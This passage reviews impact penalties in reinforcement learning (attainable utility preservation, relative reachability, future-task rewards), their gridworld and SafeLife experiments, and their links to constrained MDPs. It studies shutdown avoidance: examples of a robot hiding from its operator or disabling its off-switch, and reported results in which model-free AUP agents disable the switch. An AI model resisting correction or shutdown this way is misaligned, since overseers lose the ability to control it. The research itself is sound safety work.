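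$$r_{AUP}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

With this scale, an action that reduces every auxiliary value to zero receives a penalty of exactly $\beta$. The scale requires positive auxiliary values, but the designer can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action. The agent can learn all its Q-values together: after every move, it updates those for each auxiliary reward, recalculates the penalty and updates those for the combined reward.

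Suppose the two-vase world has four auxiliary rewards, each of which gives the robot 1 for every step it spends in one particular state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in that state forever has a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The table shows the Q-values when both vases are whole.

| State that the auxiliary reward favours | $Q_i$ for doing nothing | $Q_i$ for breaking vase 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
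| Both whole | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 8.1 | 9 | +0.9 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 8.1 | 0 | −8.1 |
| Both broken | 7.29 | 8.1 | +0.81 |

In the second row, for example, a robot that does nothing now can break vase 1 at the next step and collect a reward of 1 per step from then on, which is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. If it breaks the vase now, the rewards start one step earlier and are worth 9. The absolute changes add up to 18.81, and dividing by the scale of 33.49 gives a penalty of $0.56\beta$.

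If the robot then breaks vase 2, the changes add up to 9.9 and the scale is 18.1, so the further penalty is $0.55\beta$. This is almost as large as the penalty for the first vase because the scale has shrunk along with the robot's remaining options. With more vases and one auxiliary reward per state, the penalty for each vase is between $0.54\beta$ and $0.58\beta$, however many are already broken. A robot that broke a hundred vases one by one would receive a total penalty of over $50\beta$ before discounting. Under relative reachability with the same stepwise baseline and $\gamma_r = 1$, the total would be less than $\beta$.

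With a hundred vases, there are $2^{100}$ states, which is too many to use one auxiliary reward per state. Computing relative reachability exactly is also infeasible, because it requires comparing every pair of states. AUP can work with a small sample of auxiliary rewards instead.

### The general form

Krakovna and colleagues describe both measures as value-difference measures:

$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

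Here $x$ ranges over the things whose value the measure tracks, $w_x$ is a weight and $f$ turns each difference into a penalty.

| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Each state | Each auxiliary reward |
| $V_x(s)$ | Reachability of $x$ from $s$ | Best return from $s$ under reward $x$ |
| $w_x$ | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of auxiliary rewards |
| $f(z)$ | $\max(z, 0)$ | $\lvert z \rvert$ |

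Because $f$ applies to each difference before they are summed, a gain in one place cannot cancel a loss in another. Such cancellation is possible with empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent destroyed a vase but gained equally many new options elsewhere, its empowerment could stay the same.

Turner and colleagues present relative reachability as a special case of AUP, which is true under certain conditions. AUP must have one auxiliary reward per state, which gives the agent 1 the first time it reaches that state in an episode. The value of that reward is then $\gamma^N$ for a state $N$ steps away, which is the state's reachability. AUP must also use the same baseline as relative reachability and count only decreases. AUP as defined above counts increases too, so it does not strictly contain relative reachability, although the value-difference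 form contains both. In the two-vase world, the losses alone add up to 17.1 under AUP and 1.9 under relative reachability before averaging. The AUP total is 9 times as large because the robot keeps collecting auxiliary rewards while it stays put.

### Why gains count

AUP penalises an agent even for becoming better at something. Turner and colleagues wanted this to discourage agents from resisting correction. Suppose a robot expects its operator to switch it off at the next step unless it hides, and one auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that it is on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, doing nothing is worth 1 under this reward and hiding is worth 10. A measure that counts only losses would not penalise hiding, because hiding causes no loss compared with doing nothing. AUP gives a penalty of 9. It divides this by the scale, which is only 1, and multiplies by $\beta$, so hiding reduces the robot's reward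 by $9\beta$.

Timing creates a loophole here too. Suppose the robot can disable its off-switch at either of two steps, and the operator will switch it off only if it does so at neither. If the robot does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second. By the formula, doing nothing and disabling the switch are therefore both worth 10 at the first step, so disabling it then carries no penalty. Turner and colleagues give a penalty of 1 for this step, which would still be far too low. With rollouts, the robot compares a future in which it stays on with one in which it is off, and the penalty rises to 10 before scaling.

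Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalising gains can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than penalising losses would.

### Rewarding the next task

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from a different question: why do side effects matter? Their answer was that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase cannot put flowers in it. They therefore paid the agent an additional reward for its ability to complete an unknown future task:

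$$r_{aux}(s_t) = \beta\, D(s_t) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s_t), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps this takes from $s$, and $F(i)$ is the task's probability. If all goal states are equally likely, the sum is the average reachability of all states. If the only possible task is to return to the starting state, the formula becomes a reward for reversibility, like the one Eysenbach and colleagues gave their reset policy.

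The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that, as if the next task could interrupt the current one at any step with probability $1-\gamma$. With discounting included, the weights always add up to 1, so an agent can't collect more of this reward just by taking longer. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and the task ends after three steps, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.729. *Be Considerate* (2021) writes the reward as two cases, which makes it clear that without discounting the agent receives all of it at the end.

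In this basic form, the reward encourages the agent to protect future tasks from everyone, for instance by taking food away from a person who is about to eat it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added an imaginary reference agent that starts from the inaction baseline and pursues the same future task. The real agent gets credit only once both have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, where chance plays no part, the value of the task becomes

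$$V_i^*(s_t, s'_t) = \min\big(V_i^*(s_t),\ V_i^*(s'_t)\big),$$

so the agent gains nothing from making a task easier than it would have been by default.

This gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. With all tasks equally likely and $\gamma = 0.9$, the average value in the two-vase world is 0.9025 if the robot leaves both vases whole and 0.2025 if it breaks both. The difference, 0.70, is the relative reachability penalty in the earlier table. A penalty for lost options and a reward for options kept differ only by the value of the baseline, which the agent can't change because Krakovna and colleagues measured inaction from the start of the run. They had come to prefer this to the stepwise baseline, which gives an agent no reason to prevent a delayed harm once it has taken the action that will cause it.

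When chance plays a part, even a baseline of doing nothing is hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues imagined a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. A robot in the room should not stop the person in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. A baseline that averages the two outcomes can't meet both requirements, so the baseline has to match what would have happened on that occasion. A researcher can rerun a simulation with the same random events but without the robot's actions, but it is unclear how a robot in a real room could do so.

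## How well do impact measures work, and where do they fail?

The main experiments on impact measures date from 2018 to 2021. Most used grids with a few dozen states, where researchers could trace each behaviour to a single design choice. One series used SafeLife, a much larger game. In each experiment, the agent's reward left something out, and the researchers scored the agent on a hidden measure that included it.

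### Sushi, vases and boxes

In their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues used three grids, each designed to expose a different fault. In the sushi grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Knocking it off would be interference, which means preventing an event unrelated to the task.

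In the vase grid, the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The agent fails by offsetting if it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, so that the vase breaks as it would have in the baseline. In the box grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, while a slightly longer path pushes it to the side.

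Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures, for 10,000 episodes each and with 20 random seeds. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi grid, 0.98 on the vase grid and 0 on the box grid. So only the box grid tests whether a penalty prevents harm, while the other two test whether a penalty causes harm that an agent without one would mostly have avoided.

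| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability, discounted | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, discounted | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Pass | Pass | Pass |
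| Inaction | Attainable utility, gains and losses | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Unreachability fails the box grid under every baseline. The agent can push the box back from the side, but it ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. Both routes are therefore irreversible and carry the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one. With the starting-state baseline, unreachability passes the sushi grid, but only by accident. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect behaviour.

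These experiments had two advantages that a real designer would lack. First, the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Second, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and grid, and kept the one with the best hidden score. The experiment shows that a suitable weight exists, but someone who had not thought of the harm could not have found the weight this way, because the hidden score includes the harm that the reward omits.

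In their experiments on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues used a fairer rule for choosing the weight. They took the highest weight at which the agent still completed its current task, which requires no knowledge of side effects. They kept the sushi and box grids, included a test with a vase in the agent's path, and added two puzzles in which boxes block the way to coins. The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

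| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for reversibility has no effect in the coin puzzles, because coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't return to the starting state whatever else it does. The exact version of the future-task reward solves this problem but runs out of memory with three boxes. The neural network version can handle three boxes but leaves about a third of the side effects in place.

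### Removing one design choice at a time

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five grids. Options is another name for the box grid, and Offset is the grid with the vase on the belt. In Damage, a person paces across the route to the goal. In Correction, an operator will switch the agent off after two steps unless the agent disables the off-switch. In Interference, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent should leave the pallet alone. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task and received a hidden penalty of 2 points for a side effect.

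The full version of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. Turner and colleagues compared it with versions that each changed one design choice, and with a model-free version. The model-free version learned only by trial and error and measured each action against a single step of doing nothing.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
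| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

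Model-free AUP disables the off-switch because of the timing loophole described earlier. Comparing longer futures closes the loophole, but the agent then needs a model of its environment.

The row for relative reachability is weak evidence about the measure itself, because Turner and colleagues tested it with the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. AUP fails the same grids with those settings. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five grids if it used a stepwise baseline and also penalized gains.

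More surprisingly, five auxiliary goals were enough, although the usual number was 30. If goals had little to do with each other, a designer would need to draw an enormous number to find one that resembled "don't corner the box". Turner and colleagues concluded that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so a few arbitrary goals can substitute for the one the designer forgot.

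### SafeLife

Five grids with one possible side effect each cannot show whether this holds in a complicated world. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid where a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. SafeLife adds an agent that can walk around and create or destroy cells. It earns reward for tasks such as building grey patterns in marked areas. A careless move can set off a chain of changes that destroys green patterns already on the grid, but the agent loses no reward when this happens.

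SafeLife scores side effects by comparing the green cells with those in a world without the agent. The score is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other by moving cells. It is 0 if the agent disturbs nothing, and in the experiments below each disturbed pattern added about 4.

SafeLife has billions of states, so a random reward for each state would be impossible to learn. Turner and colleagues let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each view of the game into a single number and then reconstructs the view from it. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning a Q-function for this reward, and most of the remaining training learning the task with the AUP penalty. The table compares AUP with plain PPO, the same learning algorithm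 without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red patterns | About equal | About 75% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |

They also tried a naive penalty on every cell that differed from its initial state. It prevented more side effects than AUP in the two middle rows but earned less reward, because it charges the agent for every change, however easily the agent could undo it. AUP is more lenient about reversible changes for a reason that Turner and colleagues proved. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, then for any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 the values of the two states differ by at most

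$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

With the experiments' discount factor of 0.97, moving a crate that the agent can put back within three steps changes an auxiliary value by at most 2.9 out of a possible 33.3. In the last task, where cells appear at random, the naive agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

SafeLife provides the best evidence that an impact measure can work beyond toy problems, but that evidence has several weaknesses. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same sets of eight levels used to train them. In a separate series of runs on the easiest task, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28%, and their data suggest that the result depends heavily on which levels the agent gets. Side effects also tended to increase with the number of training levels, although AUP still caused fewer than PPO.

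Nobody has fully explained why a single auxiliary reward works. Extra auxiliary rewards reduced side effects on the small grids, but in SafeLife, four or eight worked worse than one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They suspected that the penalty might also help the agent learn its task, since AUP sometimes earned more reward than PPO. If so, some of the benefit may not come from preserving options.

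*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) reports results on SafeLife levels that the agents had not seen in training, which is a harder test of generalisation. But the method trains a separate safety agent on SafeLife's own side-effect signal, and that signal already specifies which changes matter.

### Does a more capable agent do less damage?

In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021) tested whether side effects fade as agents improve at their tasks, using SafeLife agents with no impact penalty. They trained PPO and Deep Q-Networks (DQN), an algorithm that learns Q-values with a neural network, for 5, 10 and 30 million steps. Each agent played 13,000 episodes across 13 levels of difficulty. They divided the side-effect score by the amount of green in the undisturbed world, so destroying every green cell gives a score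 of 1.

| Agent | Episodes passed | Average reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN, 30 million steps | 29.9% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PPO, 5 million steps | 68.2% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| PPO, 10 million steps | 67.8% | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| PPO, 30 million steps | 70.9% | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Random actions | 9.7% | 0.18 | 0.69 |

The DQN agent with the least training had the lowest side-effect score because it did very little. It passed fewer episodes than an agent acting at random. Training PPO for longer reduced side effects at first, but training beyond that made no difference.

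Within PPO's episodes, side effects were low when the agent earned almost no reward or nearly all of it, and highest in between. Burden and colleagues suspected that in the middle range, the agent sometimes only partly knows what to do. They also found that longer episodes tend to have more side effects. AUP's episodes were a third shorter than PPO's on the task with random cells, so some of its reduction in side effects there may have come from finishing sooner. Episode length can't explain AUP's result on the task with many green cells, where it took longer than PPO and still had fewer side effects.

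### Interference and offsetting

A starting-state baseline penalizes the agent when the sushi is eaten, just as it penalized the robot in the earlier example for the melted ice. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish away.

In their work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues made this precise. Remove the task reward, so that the agent earns only the auxiliary reward. If some policy then earns more than the baseline policy, the auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere. Suppose that the sushi is uneaten in state 0 and eaten in state 1, and that the world moves from 0 to 1 unless the agent prevents it. Let $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ be the probabilities that the next task requires each state. From state 0 the agent can still reach both, so without a baseline, keeping the dish from the customer pays whenever

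$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent gains by interfering unless the next task is at least ten times as likely to need the sushi eaten as to need it uneaten, so it normally has an incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their reference agent, which filters out tasks that would have become impossible anyway, removes this incentive in a deterministic environment. The incentive returns when the environment is random, as with the visitor who knocks over a vase one time in ten.

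Switching to the inaction baseline introduces offsetting, in which the agent rescues the vase and then puts it back on the belt. The vase breaks in that baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step after the rescue because the vase is intact. In the vase grid, the agent loses no reward by putting the vase back, so even a small penalty makes it do so. Undiscounted relative reachability avoids this because it doesn't penalize reversible changes, such as taking a vase off a belt, but it also doesn't penalize reversible changes that are harmful.

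The stepwise baseline stops offsetting, but some offsetting is desirable. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With inaction rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. A measure that penalises increases in the agent's options would even penalise closing the door, because saving the vase increases those options compared with doing nothing.

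Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended measuring impact against inaction from the start of the episode, which allows offsetting, and changing the task reward to discourage harmful offsetting. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, it loses future reward by putting the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues raised three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, because the reward accumulates as the agent works. An agent that continues to receive reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

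Lindner and colleagues suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would not be allowed to undo the consequences of its goal, such as the intact vase, but could undo anything else, such as the open door. They acknowledged that this works only for tasks with a definite goal, and someone would have to supply the graph. They considered the problem of offsetting unsolved.

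### When the baseline is chaotic or dangerous

A robot that crosses a room may eventually change the weather, because small differences grow over time. Lindner and colleagues argued that a measure that counts such differences will heavily penalise even ordinary actions like moving. If the penalty has a high weight, the robot does nothing, but a weight low enough to let it move may no longer deter serious harm.

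The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction. A robot with a crude model of physics isn't penalized for its effect on the weather because it can't foresee it, while a robot with an excellent model is penalized for all of it. Making the robot worse at prediction wouldn't solve this, because it has to predict harm to avoid it.

Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse description of the world, which leaves out fine detail, helps only partly. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that a changed storm still shows up in coarse measurements, and that an advanced system may develop a more detailed description of its own. They preferred Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities rather than two particular histories. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had turned this idea into a working method.

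AUP does something similar in a limited way. Its Q-values are averages over possible futures, so differences that the agent can't predict should largely cancel out. This may be why AUP worked in SafeLife with randomly appearing cells, while the naive penalty failed. But averaging doesn't help with effects that the agent can predict, and it doesn't distinguish harmless effects, such as a small change in the weather, from harmful ones, such as a hurricane.

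The stepwise baseline can also fail when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues described an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent can spill it without penalty under this baseline.

AUP could also penalize the driver for staying on the road. Suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step on which the car is intact, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Under this reward, steering has a value of 10, while a no-op has a value of 1 because the car crashes immediately afterwards. The penalty for steering is therefore $9\beta$, the same as the robot's penalty for hiding from its operator in the earlier example, because AUP's formula does not distinguish avoiding a crash from escaping shutdown.

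Measuring inaction from the start of the episode doesn't help if the agent takes over a moving car. If the agent does nothing, the car soon crashes, so the baseline is a wreck. A measure that counts only losses will then permit almost any damage, since a wreck leaves so few options to lose. The proposed remedy is a baseline that is safe for the task, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues noted that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to a particular task, and Lindner and colleagues added that experts would need time to design one and sometimes could not. They considered this an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for continuous control tasks.

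Inaction rollouts have a related flaw. A robot that jumps may be able to land safely, but the rollout simulates it doing nothing after leaving the ground, so the penalty includes a fall that would never happen. Lindner and colleagues proposed simulating the robot's own policy instead, but the penalty would then change whenever the policy changed, which could make learning less stable.

An agent can also do damage that doesn't affect its ability to achieve any of its auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that effects far from the agent may not change its Q-values. For example, a robot that pollutes a river downstream may still be able to do everything it could before.

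### Choosing the weight

AUP's scaling puts an upper limit on the penalty weight $\beta$. In the small grids, reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the agent's reward for finishing is $1 - \beta$. If $\beta$ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes. Model-free AUP left the off-switch alone only when $\beta$ was above 1, so every weight that made it safe in that grid also kept it from reaching the goal in the others.

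The useful range of penalty weights was also narrow in SafeLife. Turner and colleagues raised the weight gradually during training, because a large early penalty teaches the agent to stand still before it has learned the task. A final weight of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues suggested the same procedure as Armstrong and Levinstein, which is to lower the weight on the impact penalty until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues repeated the warning that, with any fixed step size, the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Smaller steps do not always help. For example, they do not help when a harmful shortcut earns 1 and a careful route earns 0.85, if the task itself requires a change with an impact of 0.4 and the shortcut adds a further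 0.05.

| Choice | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Careful route | $0.85 - 0.4\beta$ |
| Harmful shortcut | $1 - 0.45\beta$ |

The agent takes the shortcut when $\beta$ is below about 2.2 and does nothing when it is higher. The careful route beats the shortcut only when $\beta$ is above 3, where both are worse than doing nothing, so no weight produces the careful route. If the shortcut added 0.2 to the penalty instead of 0.05, any weight between 0.75 and about 2.1 would produce it. A penalty can therefore work only if the avoidable harm adds enough to it compared with the changes the task needs. Relative reachability can fail to meet this condition because its penalty levels off after a few irreversible changes.

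Even a well-chosen weight protects only against what the agent does after training. Turner and colleagues noted that an agent can still make serious mistakes while it trains with AUP, so a designer would also need safe exploration.

### Tests since 2021

Later tests are hard to find. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted both sets of AUP experiments and recast the side-effect problem as a game in which a person tells the AI its objective only after it has begun to act. Turner wrote that AUP scales to complex environments "without sacrificing performance on the intended task". This overstates the results, because AUP received less reward than PPO on the SafeLife task with many green cells. Naiff and Goel reviewed the field in 2023 and related the measures to each other mathematically.

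*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops AUP further. It replaces the Q-values in AUP with any function that scores actions, and the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the system is running. It also offers formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This was the only paper developing AUP further that turned up in a single search of one preprint archive for tests from 2022 onwards, so others may exist.

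## When is an impact penalty the same as a safety constraint?

An agent with an impact penalty maximises its task reward minus a weighted measure of impact, and a Lagrangian agent in safe RL does the same with cost in place of impact. For some impact measures, the two problems are the same. For others, they differ, either because the measure depends on information that a cost function can't represent or because changing the task has a different effect under a weight than under a budget. The derivations here come from neither literature, but they use only published definitions, and results that other people proved are attributed to them.

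### Turning AUP into a constrained MDP

The scaled AUP penalty is $c_{AUP}(s,a) = \text{Penalty}(s,a)/\text{Scale}(s)$. Once the designer has chosen the auxiliary rewards, the Q-values in this penalty depend only on the environment, not on the agent's current policy or how it reached state $s$. So $c_{AUP}$ assigns a fixed number to every state and action, which is all a CMDP requires of a cost function. The designer can therefore set a budget $d$ for its expected total, $J_{c_{AUP}}(\pi)$.

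The Lagrangian of this problem is $J(\pi) - \lambda J_{c_{AUP}}(\pi) + \lambda d$. When rewards and costs share a discount factor, as Wachi and colleagues note, the value of a weighted sum of the two is the same weighted sum of their values. The Lagrangian is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, c_{AUP}(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] + \lambda d.$$

The first term is the return of an AUP agent with weight $\beta = \lambda$, and the second term is the same for every policy. So for a fixed weight, AUP and the Lagrangian of this CMDP have the same optimal policies.

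When an agent learns its auxiliary Q-values during training, its cost function changes as they do. Turner and colleagues proved that, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, the AUP reward converges with probability 1, as do the Q-values the agent learns from it. The CMDP therefore describes the problem the agent faces after convergence, and only approximates the one it faces early in training.

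Every AUP agent also has an implicit impact budget. Let $\pi_\beta$ be an optimal policy for weight $\beta$. If another policy earned a higher return with no more impact, it would also have a higher return after the penalty, so $\pi_\beta$ would not be optimal. Hence $\pi_\beta$ earns the highest return of any policy within a budget of $J_{c_{AUP}}(\pi_\beta)$.

The designer could instead limit the total discounted penalty on every run. In the world with two vases, breaking the first adds a penalty of 0.56 and breaking the second adds 0.55. With $\gamma = 0.9$, breaking them in consecutive steps gives a total of 1.05, so a limit of 0.6 would allow one broken vase but not two in quick succession. The discounting loophole remains, however, because a robot that waits 26 steps before it breaks the second vase stays just under 0.6.

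The two traditions interpret the penalty weight differently. Turner and colleagues compare it to a regularisation parameter in supervised learning, and say that it loosely expresses how badly the designer thinks the reward may be misspecified. In a CMDP, the weight is a multiplier that follows from the budget and measures how much more return the agent could get with a slightly larger budget. Turner and colleagues knew of CMDPs but set them aside because a designer may be unable to specify all the relevant constraints. That objection applies to costs that people write by hand, but not to a cost that a program computes from randomly drawn goals.

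### A softer rule about getting home

The starting-state version of unreachability has an even older counterpart in safe exploration. Suppose that an operator recalls a robot after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, and that the robot knows the transition probabilities. Let $R(s;s_0)$ be the highest probability of ever getting from $s$ back to the starting state. The chance that the recalled robot can't get home, even if it does its best, is

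$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[1 - R(s_{t+1};s_0)\big].$$

Apart from the factor $1-\gamma$, this is the discounted total of the unreachability penalty. Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the robot get home with probability at least $\delta$ therefore becomes a CMDP constraint, with unreachability as the cost and a limit of $(1-\delta)/(1-\gamma)$. Replacing that constraint with a weighted penalty in the reward gives the impact penalty. Krakovna and colleagues noted that safe exploration methods commonly use the reachability of the starting state as a constraint.

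The match depends on assumptions about the operator and the robot's knowledge. Moldovan and Abbeel's rule also covers a robot that is unsure which world it is in, whereas the penalty assumes a known world. Averaging over recall times weakens the rule. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.98$, the budget is 0.2, and on the 39th step the rule lets the robot enter a store room with no exit, because there is less than a 2% chance that the operator will have waited that long. A rule that has to hold at every possible recall time would forbid this, as would the check that the agent in *Leave no Trace* makes before each action.

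A high enough reward also outweighs the penalty, as the penalty's designers intended. Krakovna and colleagues accepted that constraints work well when people know exactly what an agent must avoid, but considered them "too inflexible" as a general rule against side effects.

### When the cost depends on more than the current state

AUP fits into a CMDP because it compares each action with one step of doing nothing from the current state. A baseline of inaction since the start of the episode is harder to fit. Suppose a robot takes a vase off a conveyor belt at step 1, and the vase would otherwise have fallen and broken at step 4. At steps 3 and 5, the robot is standing beside the intact vase, in the same state and taking the same action. But the vase in the baseline is whole at step 3 and broken at step 5, so a measure that compares the vase's condition gives 0 at step 3 and a positive number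 at step 5. A function $c(s,a)$ can't represent this measure, because it must return the same value at both steps.

In a deterministic world, the designer can solve this by adding the baseline to the state. The state becomes a pair $(s_t, s'_t)$, where the agent's action updates $s_t$ and a no-op updates $s'_t$. The penalty depends only on this pair, so it is an ordinary cost in the enlarged problem. An environment with 1,000 states could need up to a million pairs. If every episode starts in the same state, the baseline is a fixed sequence, so adding the time step to the original state is enough. With 20-step episodes, the same environment would need about 20,000 combinations of state and time.

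Randomness causes a deeper difficulty. Suppose the visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, and the robot leaves both the visitor and the vase alone. The vase then breaks with probability 0.1 in both the actual room and the baseline. If the same random events drive both histories, the two always agree and the robot receives no penalty. If a program simulates the baseline independently, they disagree with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and the robot is penalized for a difference it did not cause. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so the MDP doesn't determine the penalty, and the designer has to add a rule that links the two histories. AUP doesn't need such a rule because it compares averages over possible futures.

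| Impact penalty | Can it serve as a cost in a CMDP? |
|---|---|
| AUP, compared with one step of doing nothing | Yes |
| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline, deterministic world | Yes |
| Unreachability of a fixed starting state | Yes |
| Inaction from the start, deterministic world | Yes, after adding the baseline or a clock to the state |
| Inaction from the start, random world | Only with a rule linking the two histories |
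| Rollouts that follow the agent's own policy | No, because the cost changes with the policy |

Safe RL also enlarges the state when a limit applies to every run, because the agent then has to carry its remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues write this budget as $\eta_t$ and update it after each step:

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs, and $\eta_0$ is the original limit. This formula explains why the robot waits 26 steps between vases. After the first vase, its remaining budget is 0.038. Dividing by 0.9 raises an unspent budget by 11% per step, so the remainder is eventually enough for the second vase.

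The two additions to the state require different information, though. An engineer can calculate the remaining budget from a log of what the robot did, but calculating the baseline requires a model of the environment, because the baseline comes from a history that never took place.

### One weight or one budget for two tasks

Even when the penalty and the cost are the same function, a designer has to choose whether to fix its weight or its budget. The vase and the omelette show how much this choice matters. In each task in the table, the agent can take an action with an impact of 1 or an alternative with none.

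| Task | Reward with impact 1 | Reward with no impact | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the room | 10 (vase breaks) | 8 (vase survives) | No impact |
| Make an omelette | 50 (eggs break) | 0 (no omelette) | Impact 1 |

With a weight of 3, breaking the vase is worth 7 and sparing it is worth 8, while breaking the eggs is worth 47 and sparing them is worth 0. The agent therefore correctly spares the vase and breaks the eggs, as it would with any weight between 2 and 50.

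A budget that applies to each task separately can't protect the vase and still allow the omelette. A budget of 0 forbids both breaking the vase and making the omelette, while a budget of 1 permits both. With a budget of 0.5 on the average impact, the agent breaks the vase on half of its trips and makes half of the omelettes.

At a budget of 0.5, the multiplier is 2 for crossing the room and 50 for the omelette, because those are the amounts of reward that a unit of impact earns in each task. A common budget therefore fixes the amount of impact and lets the multiplier vary between tasks, while a common weight fixes the penalty per unit of impact and lets the amount of impact vary with the reward it earns.

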